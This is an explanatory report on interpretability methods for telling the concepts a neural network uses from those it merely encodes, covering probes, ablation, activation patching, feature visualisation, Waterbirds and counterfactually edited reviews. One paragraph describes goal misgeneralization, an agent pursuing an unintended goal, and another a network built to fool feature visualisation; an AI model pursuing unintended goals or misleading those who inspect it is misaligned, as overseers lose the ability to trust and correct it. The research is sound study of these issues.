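# Telling the concepts a model uses from the context it merely encodes

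## What it means to encode a concept and what it means to use it

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the network's weights, which are the numbers it multiplies by. The procedure runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights until most of the outputs are right. The network can learn anything that reliably goes along with the right answer. If nearly every phone in the training photographs has a hand around it, hands are good evidence for phones, and a network that learns to detect phones will probably learn something about hands too.

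In this report, a *concept* is a property of the input that a researcher asks about, such as "phone" or "past tense". A *context cue* is something that usually accompanies a concept in the training data without being part of it, such as the hand that appears with a phone. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have many ways to find concepts and cues in a model, but showing that the model's output depends on them is much harder. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can carry information that its later layers never use, such as leftovers from earlier processing.

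### A phone detector with two numbers

Take a toy detector, small enough to check on paper. Its earlier layers have already boiled each picture down to two numbers: *phone*, which is 1 if the picture contains a phone and 0 if not, and *hand*, which works the same way. The last step computes

score = a × phone + b × hand

and the detector reports a phone whenever the score is 2 or more. Compare a phone-weighted version, with a = 4 and b = 0, and a hand-weighted version, with a = 1 and b = 3.

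| Picture | Phone-weighted (4, 0) | Hand-weighted (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Phone in a hand | 4, phone | 4, phone |
| Neither | 0, no phone | 0, no phone |
| Phone alone | 4, phone | 1, no phone |
| Hand alone | 0, no phone | 3, phone |

Suppose every training picture shows either a phone in a hand or no phone and no hand. The two versions give the same score on all of these pictures, as does any version where a and b add up to 4. More pictures of the same kind will not separate them, because there is no error left to correct. They differ only on the kinds of pictures that the training set left out. The hand-weighted version gives a phone lying on a table a score of 1, where the other version gives it 4, so it misses the phone. It gives an empty hand a score of 3, where the other gives it 0, so it reports a phone that isn't there. In all four rows, it reports a phone exactly when a hand is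 present, so it is really a hand detector. The hand is a *proxy*, a cue that coincides with the intended one during training but may not do so later.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models in *Position*, arguing that nobody can test whether sentiment varies independently of topic without cases where only one of them changes. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

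### Reading a concept out

*Activations* are the numbers that a network computes while it processes an input. The toy detector has two that matter. BERT, a sentence encoder from 2018, has 768 for each piece of text at each of its 12 layers. A list of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and a *direction* is a line in that space along which researchers think a concept varies. In the toy, "hand" is the second axis. In real networks, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions that run across many neurons.

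A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a concept from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. Probes are usually linear, which means they multiply the activations by learned weights, add a constant and turn the result into a prediction. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains that researchers usually take a probe's success to mean that the model has learned information relevant to the concept. A model *encodes* a concept when someone can recover the concept from its activations. As a precaution, researchers can train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, the original probe's accuracy mostly reflects the probe's ability to fit labels, rather than what the model has learned.

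A probe for "hand" reads the toy detector's second number and gets every picture right in both versions, even though the phone-weighted version multiplies that number by zero in the next step. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, call an encoding "functional" if the model relies on it and "spurious" if it does not. They argue that a model cannot use a property that nobody could extract from its activations, but that being able to extract a property does not show that the model uses it. In some cases, researchers could read information out of BERT and then remove it without harm.

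In the training pictures, a phone appears exactly when a hand does, so a probe for "hand" could get a perfect result by reading the model's number for "phone" and ignoring its number for "hand". Even to show that the model encodes "hand", we need to test the probe on pictures of empty hands and of phones without hands.

### Changing something and watching the output

A model *uses* a concept when changing that concept, with the rest held fixed, changes the model's output. For an input x and a concept c:

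effect of c on x = S(x) − S(x with c changed)

S can be any number the researcher reads off the output, such as the detector's score or the probability of a particular word. Unlike the probe, the effect on S distinguishes the two versions. For a picture of a phone in a hand, changing *hand* from 1 to 0 has an effect of 4 − 4 = 0 in the phone-weighted version and 4 − 1 = 3 in the hand-weighted one.

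Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives a stricter version, which requires task performance to get worse when information about the property is reduced and the activations are otherwise unchanged. This requirement doesn't suit context cues, because removing one can improve performance. Given a picture of an empty hand, the hand-weighted detector wrongly reports a phone. Deleting *hand* corrects the error, yet the detector was plainly using the hand. For the purpose of this report, a change in performance in either direction therefore counts as evidence of use.

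The simplest way to make the change is to use a *counterfactual input*, which differs from the original in only one respect, and see whether the output changes. For example, a phone photographed in a hand can be photographed again on a table. This method tests the whole network at once and needs no access to its internals. However, most real edits change more than one thing.

*Ablation* removes a component, or a piece of information, from the activations. The crude form overwrites some activations with zero, and a gentler form overwrites them with their average over a dataset. The choice can change the result. When the hand-weighted detector is given a picture of a phone in a hand, setting *hand* to zero lowers the score to 1, and the detector no longer reports a phone. If half the training pictures contain a hand, the average is 0.5, and using it lowers the score only to 2.5, so the detector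 still reports a phone. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose putting all such replacements on one scale, where +1 is the intact activation, 0 is halfway between two contrasting inputs, and −1 is the value from the opposite input. On that scale, the averaging here is a dose of 0 and the zeroing is a dose of −1, so different results are to be expected.

For a concept spread over many neurons, researchers often use *amnesic probing*. They train a probe with weights w and subtract from the activations h whatever lies along w:

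h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

Removing a clean hand direction, w = (0, 1), turns the activations (1, 1) into (1, 0), as intended. But a probe fitted on the original training pictures will most likely weight the two numbers equally, giving w = (1, 1), and the same formula then turns (1, 1) into (0, 0). This removes the phone too, so the phone-weighted detector drops from 4 to 0 and appears to have been using hands. A common control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen directions. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes this control, along with the requirement that an intervention alter one factor and leave the others as intact as possible. The random control detects general damage to the network, but it would not detect this mistake, which comes from a direction that mixes two concepts.

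*Activation patching* replaces some of a network's activations on one input with its activations on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers can save the model's activations on "The Louvre is in", use them to overwrite some of its activations on the Colosseum sentence, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The two sentences differ only in the landmark, so a shift suggests that the overwritten activations carry the landmark. Patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead find the activations that carry the language. Ablation is not targeted in this way and can disturb everything that the chosen activations carry.

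*Steering* adds a chosen direction v to the activations to shift the model's behaviour: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers often get v by averaging the activations on inputs with the concept and subtracting the average on inputs without it. On the toy's training pictures that difference is (1, 1), so steering would again move hand and phone together. Even when v isolates one concept, steering is limited evidence that the model ordinarily uses it, because strong steering can change the output through routes the model does not normally take. Barez and colleagues list this problem among the method's limits.

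Joshi and colleagues use a model's refusal of harmful requests to illustrate what researchers can conclude from probes and interventions. A successful probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, while a successful intervention shows that changing that layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. Neither shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for a new kind of prompt.

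### What switches a feature on, and what the feature does

Harding splits a network in two at whichever layer the researcher is studying. The upstream part turns the input into activations, and the downstream part turns those activations into an output. People often confuse whether the context helps to activate an internal feature with whether later computation relies on that feature. *Feature* here means a neuron or direction inside the network that researchers associate with a concept. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain with some justice in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field also uses the word for the property of the input, which makes the confusion worse.

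Suppose the toy model has another layer, with a unit that researchers have labelled "phone". Its activation is 1 × phone + 3 × hand, and a caption writer mentions a phone whenever the unit reaches 2. The same layer also holds a leftover copy of *hand* that nothing uses. One researcher ablates the leftover copy, sees no change in the caption and concludes that hands do not matter. Another ablates the "phone" unit, sees the word vanish and concludes that the caption depends on phones. Both conclusions are wrong, although the experiments are sound. If the phone is on a table instead of in a hand, the unit drops from 4 to 1 and the caption no longer mentions the phone. The hand had its influence before the layer where either researcher intervened. Conversely, a hand may strongly activate a unit that has no influence on the output.

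Real features show a similar split. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that activates mainly on text about business and competition but, when amplified, pushes the model towards words about war. It takes both halves to see that the feature promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". They also tested how well automatic descriptions capture each half. For the output half, they generated text with the feature amplified and with each of two random features amplified, then asked a judge model which of the three sets of text fitted the description. For one group of features in the language model Gemma-2, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time when descriptions were based on the most activating inputs and 56% when they were based on the words the feature promotes. Guessing would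 give 33%. The input-based descriptions were usually better at predicting what activates a feature.

Sometimes it is easy to describe what activates a feature or how the feature affects the output, but not both. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the inputs that activate it follow no simple pattern. A researcher who looked only at those inputs might well have dismissed the feature as noise.

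### Degrees of use

Use is more complicated than yes or no. An even-weighted detector with a = 2 and b = 2 also scores 4 on a phone in a hand and 0 on an empty picture, so it fits the training data as well as the other versions. Removing the hand from a picture of a phone in a hand lowers the score to 2, which is still enough for a positive verdict. Adding a hand to an empty picture raises the score to 2, which is also enough. The hand is therefore *sufficient* for the verdict but not *necessary*, and the same is true of the phone.

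The findings therefore depend on the test. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish patching corrupted activations into a normal run, which shows what is necessary to maintain a behaviour, from patching normal activations into a corrupted run, which shows what is sufficient to restore it. Running only one kind of patch can miss components that matter. Breaking two components one at a time finds neither if either would do, and restoring them one at a time finds neither if the model needs both.

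Use can also be partial. In the even-weighted detector, the hand supplies half of the score for a phone in a hand, but removing the hand doesn't change the verdict. Whether the detector uses the hand therefore depends on whether one measures the score or the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues measured something similar in four language models that had to judge statements true or false. They replaced the values of one neuron in one model, and of two neurons in each of the others, with the values from the opposite statement. This removed 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. That is a large share for so few neurons, but much of the effect still runs through other parts of the model.

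Information held in reserve is hard to classify as used or merely encoded. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) ablated, or disabled, one attention layer of a language model (a layer that moves information between words) and found that another attention layer partly compensated by increasing its effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the backup restored about 70% of what the original had contributed. Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) described this self-repair as imperfect and noisy. Because of it, ablation can make an important component look minor.

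Ahmad and colleagues think that much self-repair happens because some neurons constantly oppose the main signal, rather than because a backup switches on. Deleting the signal also removes their opposition, which offsets part of the loss. One Gemma-2 neuron worked against the correct verdict in the intact model, and its opposition shrank steadily as they weakened the main signal. Of the 81 downstream components they tested, 68 changed roughly in proportion to how much the signal was weakened, and 52 of those opposed the signal in this way. The evidence comes mostly from one true-or-false task and from components associated with words about truth and falsity, so it may not cover every case of self-repair. Under either explanation, an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the model does not use the information.

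Whether a model uses a concept also depends on which inputs are considered. The hand never changes the even-weighted detector's output on pictures that contain a phone, but it determines the output on pictures without one. A researcher who tested only photographs of phones would correctly report that removing hands makes no difference on those photographs, but would be wrong to expect the same on photographs without phones. Likewise, patching supports no claim about behaviour outside the prompts that the researcher chose.

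The goal of an agent, a network that learns to act by earning rewards, can be ambiguous in the same way. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though the training reward was correct. For example, one agent had always found a coin at the end of the level. When it was moved, the agent still ran to the end and ignored the coin.

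## Image classifiers: objects and their usual surroundings

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), working at Google, generated pictures that strongly activated particular outputs of an image classifier, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as "banana" or "fork". The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. In *Inceptionism*, they suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

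The arm is a context cue, like the hand around the phone. The pictures can't establish that the network needed an arm to recognise a dumbbell. The obvious test would be to show the network dumbbells lying on the floor, but Mordvintsev and colleagues did not report doing this.

### Drawing a picture that excites an output

The technique behind these pictures is *activation maximisation*. A classifier computes a score for each category, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. To draw a dumbbell, a researcher starts with an image of random noise and computes the dumbbell logit S. The researcher also computes how much S would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter, changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises S, and repeats:

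x ← x + η × ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image and η is the step size. Activation maximisation adjusts the image and keeps the weights fixed, the reverse of training.

The target can also be a single neuron or a whole layer. For generating an image of a category, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert recommend in *Feature Visualization* (2017) maximizing the logit rather than the probability. The easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other categories less likely, which does little to make the picture look more like a dumbbell.

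Without constraints, the procedure produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that the network responds to strongly. Researchers suppress these patterns by penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. They can also use a second model that has learned what realistic images look like. This gives the most lifelike results but makes it hard to tell which parts of the picture came from the classifier. If the second model has learned that hands often appear with phones, it may add the hand itself. Mordvintsev and colleagues used a much weaker constraint, which required the image to share some general statistics with natural photographs, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. That constraint is unlikely to have supplied an arm, so the arms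 probably came from the classifier.

### Why the strongest examples overstate a cue

Suppose a feature inside a network has the activation

1 × phone + 0.1 × hand

A unit whose activation is 1.1 for a phone in a hand, 1 for a phone alone, and 0.1 for a hand alone is a good phone detector with a slight sensitivity to hands. But if a researcher ranks a large photo collection by activation, the top hundred photos will all show a phone in a hand, provided the collection has that many. Removing the hand from any of them would lower the activation by only about 9%.

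Activation maximisation has the same problem. Adding a hand always raises the activation a little, so the procedure keeps adding hands until the activation stops rising. It would produce the same picture if the weight on hands were 3 instead of 0.1. Space in a real image is limited, so a strong cue can crowd out a weak one, but in general the picture is better evidence of whether a cue raises the activation than of how much.

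Still, Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause. If the weight on hands were exactly zero and every phone in the collection were in a hand, the top-ranked photographs would all show hands, but nothing in the optimisation would favour drawing one. The arms in the optimised pictures of dumbbells are therefore some evidence that arms raised the dumbbell score.

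An optimised picture can also include things that the feature does not need. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron whose optimised picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. They then optimised several pictures at once, adding a term that rewarded differences between them, and some of the results had no eyes. The neuron responded mostly to the texture of fur. One of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

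A more serious worry is that an optimised picture may have little to do with how the network processes photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a network in which this happens. They took a unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts, and connected both to a new unit through a switch. The switch was a small classifier trained to distinguish photographs from optimised images, which it did correctly 99.5% of the time. It let the feather signal through for photographs, and the doughnut signal through for anything that looked like an optimised image, including the noise from which optimisation starts. The new unit therefore responded to feathers in photographs, while activation maximisation produced an image of a doughnut. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only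 from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Google's dumbbell network presumably contains no such switch, but Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary network, InceptionV1. For each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for two photographs of the same category, for two photographs of different categories, and for a photograph and an optimised picture of the same category. In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a photograph of a cat were no more similar to those for an optimised cat than to those for a photograph of a pizza or an aeroplane. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, because an optimised picture has odd colours and textures, but it is harder to dismiss in the middle layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects. The optimised cat apparently activates the "cat" output largely through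 different computations than a photograph does.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing where a function is highest and lowest, and its values there, is generally not enough to predict its values elsewhere. In the worst case, the best possible guess is the midpoint between those two values. The result applies even to weighted sums of two or more inputs, such as the toy phone detector. A detector with weights of 3 on phones and 1 on hands reaches its maximum of 4 on a phone in a hand and its minimum of 0 on an empty picture. So does a detector with weights of 1 and 3. Their optimised pictures would be identical, but a phone on a table scores 3 with the first detector and 1 with the second, so only the first score is above the toy's threshold of 2. They recommend using optimised pictures to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it.

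### Noodles in a frying pan

The Activation Atlas is a good example of exploration followed by a test. For *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues ran a million photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They arranged these sets of activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then divided the map into a grid and generated an optimised image for the average activations in each cell. They also estimated how much each cell supported each category by multiplying its activations by the rate at which the category's logit rose with them.

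Comparing the maps for two categories let the researchers look for differences between them. One noticeable difference between "wok" and "frying pan" was that something that looked like noodles appeared on the wok side. This suggested that the network might use noodles to tell a wok from a frying pan. To test this, the researchers pasted a small picture of noodles into a photograph labelled "frying pan".

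The noodles were less effective than Carter and colleagues' other examples at lowering the photograph's original classification. In a similar test, pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top category to "great white shark", apparently because the same feature responded to red stitching and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. Carter and colleagues thought the noodles' weaker effect made sense, because the noodle pictures lay closer to the middle of the comparison and so favoured woks only slightly. They suspected that the training set contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles, which is plausible, but they did not report a count.

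An edited photograph suggested that the noodles only modestly influenced whether the network answered "wok", although they stood out on the map and a reader could easily have thought they played a major part. A single photograph can't settle the size of the effect, and pasting noodles into a frying pan tests only whether they can push the answer towards "wok". Removing noodles from photographs of woks would test whether the network relies on them to recognise woks.

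Carter and colleagues also tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 photographs from the relevant category. The patches changed the answer to the intended category in about two photographs out of five, or about one in two when the researchers could choose the best of the four corners. Any patch could change the answer by hiding the original object, so they used patches of random noise as a control. But they had chosen patches that looked promising on the map, so the success rate does not apply to every cue that a map might suggest.

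### Birds on the wrong background

Cues are hard to test systematically with ordinary photographs because nobody controls which things appear together. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) point out in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that most pictures of tench in ImageNet, the labelled photographs InceptionV1 was trained on, show a fisherman holding the fish. A researcher who wants to know whether a network relies on the fisherman needs many pictures of tench without one.

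Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, got around this by making their own pictures. They took bird photographs that came with an exact outline of each bird, and divided the species into waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) and landbirds (all the rest). They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a background of either water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. In the test set, each kind was split evenly between the two backgrounds. The network had to classify the bird and ignore the background. The dataset, *Waterbirds*, became a standard test for this problem.

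The group sizes in the table come from *Mind the GAP* (2024). The accuracies for each group come from *Just Train Twice* (2021) and are for a network with standard training.

| Group | Training pictures | Test pictures | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 96.3% |

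Accuracy is 26 percentage points lower for landbirds and almost 24 lower for waterbirds when the background doesn't match the bird. Sagawa and colleagues chose the backgrounds themselves, so nothing else should differ systematically between the landbirds on land and the landbirds on water. The drop is therefore good evidence that the network used the background. It also used the bird, since a network that used only the background would have got every mismatched picture wrong, and this one got nearly three quarters of them right.

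The usual way of reporting accuracy hides almost all of this. The network's average is 97.3% because it weights each group by its share of the training set, where mismatched pictures are rare. Counting every test picture equally would lower the average to about 86%. A rule that used only the background would score 95% on the training set.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how heavily a particular network relies on the background. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same pictures in several ways. With ordinary settings and long training, it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. With a strong penalty on large weights, it scored 95.7% on average and 21.3% on its worst group. When they stopped after a single pass through the data, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%. As with the toy detector, the training data didn't determine how much weight the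 cue would get, which here depended on the training procedure.

Labeling errors in Waterbirds make the measured accuracies slightly less reliable. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that the dataset labels three landbird species, including the western meadowlark, as waterbirds, so a network that correctly classified a meadowlark as a landbird would be marked wrong. These errors affect waterbirds on both backgrounds, however, so they can't easily explain the large gap in accuracy between the two.

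### Retraining the last layer

A network can misclassify a gull in a forest for two reasons. It may never have learned to tell a gull from a forest bird, so it could only use the background. Or its activations may distinguish the birds well, but its final decision gives too much weight to the trees. Either failure could produce the same accuracy on the four groups.

Kirichenko and colleagues separated these possibilities with two experiments. In the simpler one, they trained networks on pictures with different shares of matching backgrounds and tested them on birds pasted onto plain grey. The table gives each network's accuracy on its worst group.

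| Matching backgrounds in training | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Without the background, all three networks classified the birds about equally well. One network had never seen a mismatched picture, so it could have classified every training picture correctly from the background alone. It still distinguished the birds almost as well as the network with balanced training.

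They also trained a network on images with only grey backgrounds. It scored 95.5% on grey backgrounds but 75.2% on its worst group once the original backgrounds returned, although it could not have learned from its training images that water goes with waterbirds. Unfamiliar backgrounds alone can evidently lower accuracy a lot. A low worst-group score is therefore not enough to show that a network relies on a learned association. The gap in accuracy between matching and mismatched backgrounds is better evidence.

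The other experiment changed the network instead of the pictures. The network, a ResNet-50, turns each picture into 2,048 activations, and its last layer takes a weighted sum of these, as the toy detector does. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on pictures in which all four groups were equally common. These pictures came from a validation set, which researchers hold back from training. Its smallest groups had 133 pictures each, so each balanced set contained only 532. They drew ten such sets, trained a last layer on each and averaged the weights.

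Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, again weighted by the training proportions, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when a network stops using a cue that usually helps.

The new layer could only reweight activations that the network was already computing, so the information about the bird must have been in those activations even while the old last layer relied on the background. To check whether 532 pictures could have taught the network about birds from nothing, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained all the layers from scratch on balanced validation pictures, and the worst-group accuracy was 35.6%. In a harsher test, they removed every mismatched picture from the original training data. The resulting network had a worst-group accuracy of 31.9%, and retraining only its last layer on balanced pictures raised this to 89.9%.

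The new last layer is in effect a probe for the type of bird. The original network had different weights in that layer, so the probe does not show how the original made its decisions. The evidence that the original used the background comes from the mismatched pictures.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested how the network combines the bird and the background. They gave it each test picture in three versions: the complete picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The sum of the logits for the bird and the background was a good approximation of the logit for the complete picture. So the network processes the two almost independently and adds them up at the end, which is why changing the last layer works so well here. If a network mixed bird and background earlier, its last layer might have no separate bird features to reweight.

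The network can be misled by birds as well as by backgrounds, so it has no particular bias towards backgrounds. When the task was reversed, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird was the misleading cue, its worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on complete pictures and 93.1% on backgrounds alone.

### Where the information about the bird came from

The recovery is limited evidence of what a network learns from Waterbirds, because most of what this one encoded about birds seems to have come from its earlier training on ImageNet, which contains a great many animals. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the ImageNet network without any training on Waterbirds and fitted only a new last layer, it scored 88.7% on the worst group. A network trained from scratch on Waterbirds scored 6.9%, and retraining its last layer raised that to only 53.9%. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training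 pictures, which is a small number for learning visual features.

The same check gave a different result on CelebA, a larger dataset of celebrity photographs, where the task is to say whether the person is blond. Blond men make up about 1% of the training pictures, so being male is a strong cue for not being blond. A network trained from scratch scored 39.8% on its worst group, and retraining the last layer raised this to 85.0%. The network must therefore have learned about hair colour from the biased data.

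A third set of pictures, the Dominoes datasets, shows why a successful probe needs a control. Each picture has two halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easy to tell apart, and the bottom half shows something harder, such as a 7 or a 9. The label depends on the bottom half, but in the most extreme version the top half also matches the label in every training picture. Networks trained on this version used only the top half and had 0% accuracy on their worst group. Yet a new last layer could distinguish the 7s from the 9s with 99% accuracy.

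To check whether the network had learned about 7s and 9s, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a control network on only the 0s and 1s, and fitted a last layer to its activations in the same way. The control distinguished 7s from 9s with 92% accuracy, although its training pictures included neither. Features that are good for telling 0 from 1 are evidently useful for other digits too. Only the difference between 92% and the original network's 99% is evidence that the original network had learned something specific about the lower half. When the lower half showed clothes, or cars and trucks, and the top still matched perfectly, there was no clear difference between the two networks. When the top matched in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, the original networks did better than the control on every version. A few exceptions in the training data were enough to make the network learn the harder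 feature, even where it still relied heavily on the easy one.

### Reporting objects that are not there

A *vision-language model* takes a picture and a question and answers in words. Such models sometimes report objects that are not in the picture, and one suspected reason is that the picture contains things that usually appear with them. For example, a model shown a table laid with plates might report a fork. But it might also make this error because it says yes to most questions, or because it mistook a knife for a fork. To show that the plates caused the error, a researcher has to remove them from the picture and check whether the model still reports a fork.

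Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did roughly this in *Causal-HalBench*. They took 757 photographs of everyday scenes and used an image generator to replace an object in each with something that rarely appears in such a setting. After discarding poor results by hand, they had 1,387 edited pictures. They then asked the model whether the pictures contained objects that often accompany the *replaced* object but were absent before and after the edit, so the right answer was always no. If the replaced object had been prompting the model to say yes, the model's accuracy on these questions should rise after the edit. They also asked about an object present in both versions, where the right answer was yes.

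| Model | Absent companions: before → after | Object still present: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 75.2% → 85.4% | 91.0% → 85.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 72.4% → 79.5% | 88.9% → 86.1% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 78.1% → 80.9% | 89.8% → 86.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 81.1% → 82.2% | 90.9% → 86.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 94.8% → 95.0% | 82.8% → 79.2% |

Kimi-VL wrongly reported an absent object in 24.8% of cases when the object that usually accompanies it was in the image. After an edit replaced that accompanying object, the rate fell to 14.6%, a drop of about two fifths. The rate for LLaVA-OneVision barely changed, so co-occurrence does not influence every model equally. Context may still have contributed to the remaining errors, since the edit left the rest of the scene unchanged.

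The edit could also have made the pictures look strange, and a model might be less likely to answer yes to any question about a strange picture. Its accuracy would then rise on questions where the answer is no and fall on questions where the answer is yes, which is the pattern in the table. One result counts against this explanation, at least for Kimi-VL. When Xu and colleagues asked about the newly inserted object, which was also unusual for the scene, the model correctly answered yes 92.6% of the time. The drop in accuracy on objects still present is harder to interpret, because the image generator may have damaged them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such damage could interfere with the results.

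Newer models still make mistakes on edited pictures of this kind. For *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) erased one member of a common pair from real photographs, such as the wheels under a skateboard, and then asked about the missing part. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from 2026, answered 48.0% of the questions correctly. Asking it to reason step by step first made little difference (46.4%). But many of the questions were deliberately leading. One reminded the model that skateboards typically have four wheels before asking it to describe what was underneath, and another asked what the wheels were made of. The score therefore depends on the wording as well as the picture, and cannot be compared with the Causal-HalBench figures to judge how much the companion objects matter.

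As with the birds, some of these models may encode the right answer without using it. LLaVA-1.5 consists of CLIP's image encoder, which turns the picture into activations, and a language model, which produces the answer. *NoLan* (2026) describes a test on pictures where LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly about whether an object was present. Comparing CLIP's activations for the picture with its activations for a text naming the object showed with high accuracy whether the object was there. The image encoder's activations evidently contained the information, and the mistake came later. But the comparison relied on CLIP's text encoder, which is not part of LLaVA, so the same information may be harder for the language model to extract.

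## Written reviews edited to change one thing at a time

The pictures in Waterbirds could be given new backgrounds because a bird has an outline to cut along. The opinion in a film review is harder to separate, since it may lie in a few adjectives, a sarcastic aside or a mark out of ten. Changing only the opinion therefore means rewriting the review.

### Film reviews with the opposite verdict

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to edit 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, half positive and half negative. Each edited review had to deserve the opposite label and stay coherent, and the editors were told to make no unnecessary changes. Rejecting failed attempts left 2,440 reviews with one rewrite each, including 1,707 pairs for training and 488 for testing.

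An invented pair gives the idea:

- Original: "This romantic comedy, set in Lisbon, kept me smiling to the end. 8 out of 10."
- Rewrite: "This romantic comedy, set in Lisbon, kept me yawning to the end. 3 out of 10."

A classifier that relies on "smiling" and "8" will change its answer, but one that relies on "romantic" will not. In the IMDb data, "romantic" tends to appear in positive reviews and "horror" in negative ones, and simple classifiers trained on the original reviews gave both words large weights. These words are context cues, since a romantic film can be bad.

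The table compares BERT with a linear classifier whose only input is how often each word appears in a review. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training reviews | Word counts: originals | Word counts: rewrites | BERT: originals | BERT: rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 rewrites | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400, both kinds | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
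| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The word-count classifier trained on originals did no better than guessing on the rewrites. Context cues may not explain all of this drop, because editors often turned praise into sarcasm, which is hard to detect from word counts. But sarcasm can't be the main obstacle, since the same kind of classifier got 87.3% of the rewrites right after training on both originals and rewrites.

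Kaushik and colleagues tested whether the unedited text was predictive by deleting from the training originals every passage the editors had changed, then training on the rest. The remaining text is compatible with either verdict, yet the word-count classifier still scored 57.8% on complete originals. That is only slightly better than chance, but a long review contains many weakly predictive words, and together they can outweigh the few that an editor changed. BERT scored 49.2% on this test and lost much less accuracy on the rewrites than the word-count classifier did. It had already learned from a far larger body of text, where the same cues may not have held.

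Training on both originals and rewrites works because words the editors leave alone become equally common in positive and negative reviews. Suppose "horror" appears in 100 original training reviews, 70 negative and 30 positive. If the editors never touch the word, the rewrites add 30 negative and 70 positive reviews, so "horror" now appears in 100 of each and no longer predicts the label. Adding more originals is a poor substitute, since even 19,000 of them raised the word-count classifier's accuracy on rewrites only to 60.9%.

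High accuracy on rewrites could also come from learning the editors' habits. BERT could tell rewrites from originals 77.3% of the time, so the editors left traces. Tests on other reviews are therefore more convincing. On Amazon product reviews, BERT scored 85.1% after training on a mix of originals and rewrites, and 80.0% after training on the same number of reviews, all originals. Most of the other classifiers improved too.

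### Cues that the editors miss

The cancelling applies to everything the editors leave alone, including words that should count. If they always rewrite remarks about the acting and never remarks about the plot, "a dull plot" will appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, and the classifier will learn to ignore it. Editors do differ in what they change. When two people rewrote the same film review, they both changed only about a quarter of the places that either of them changed.

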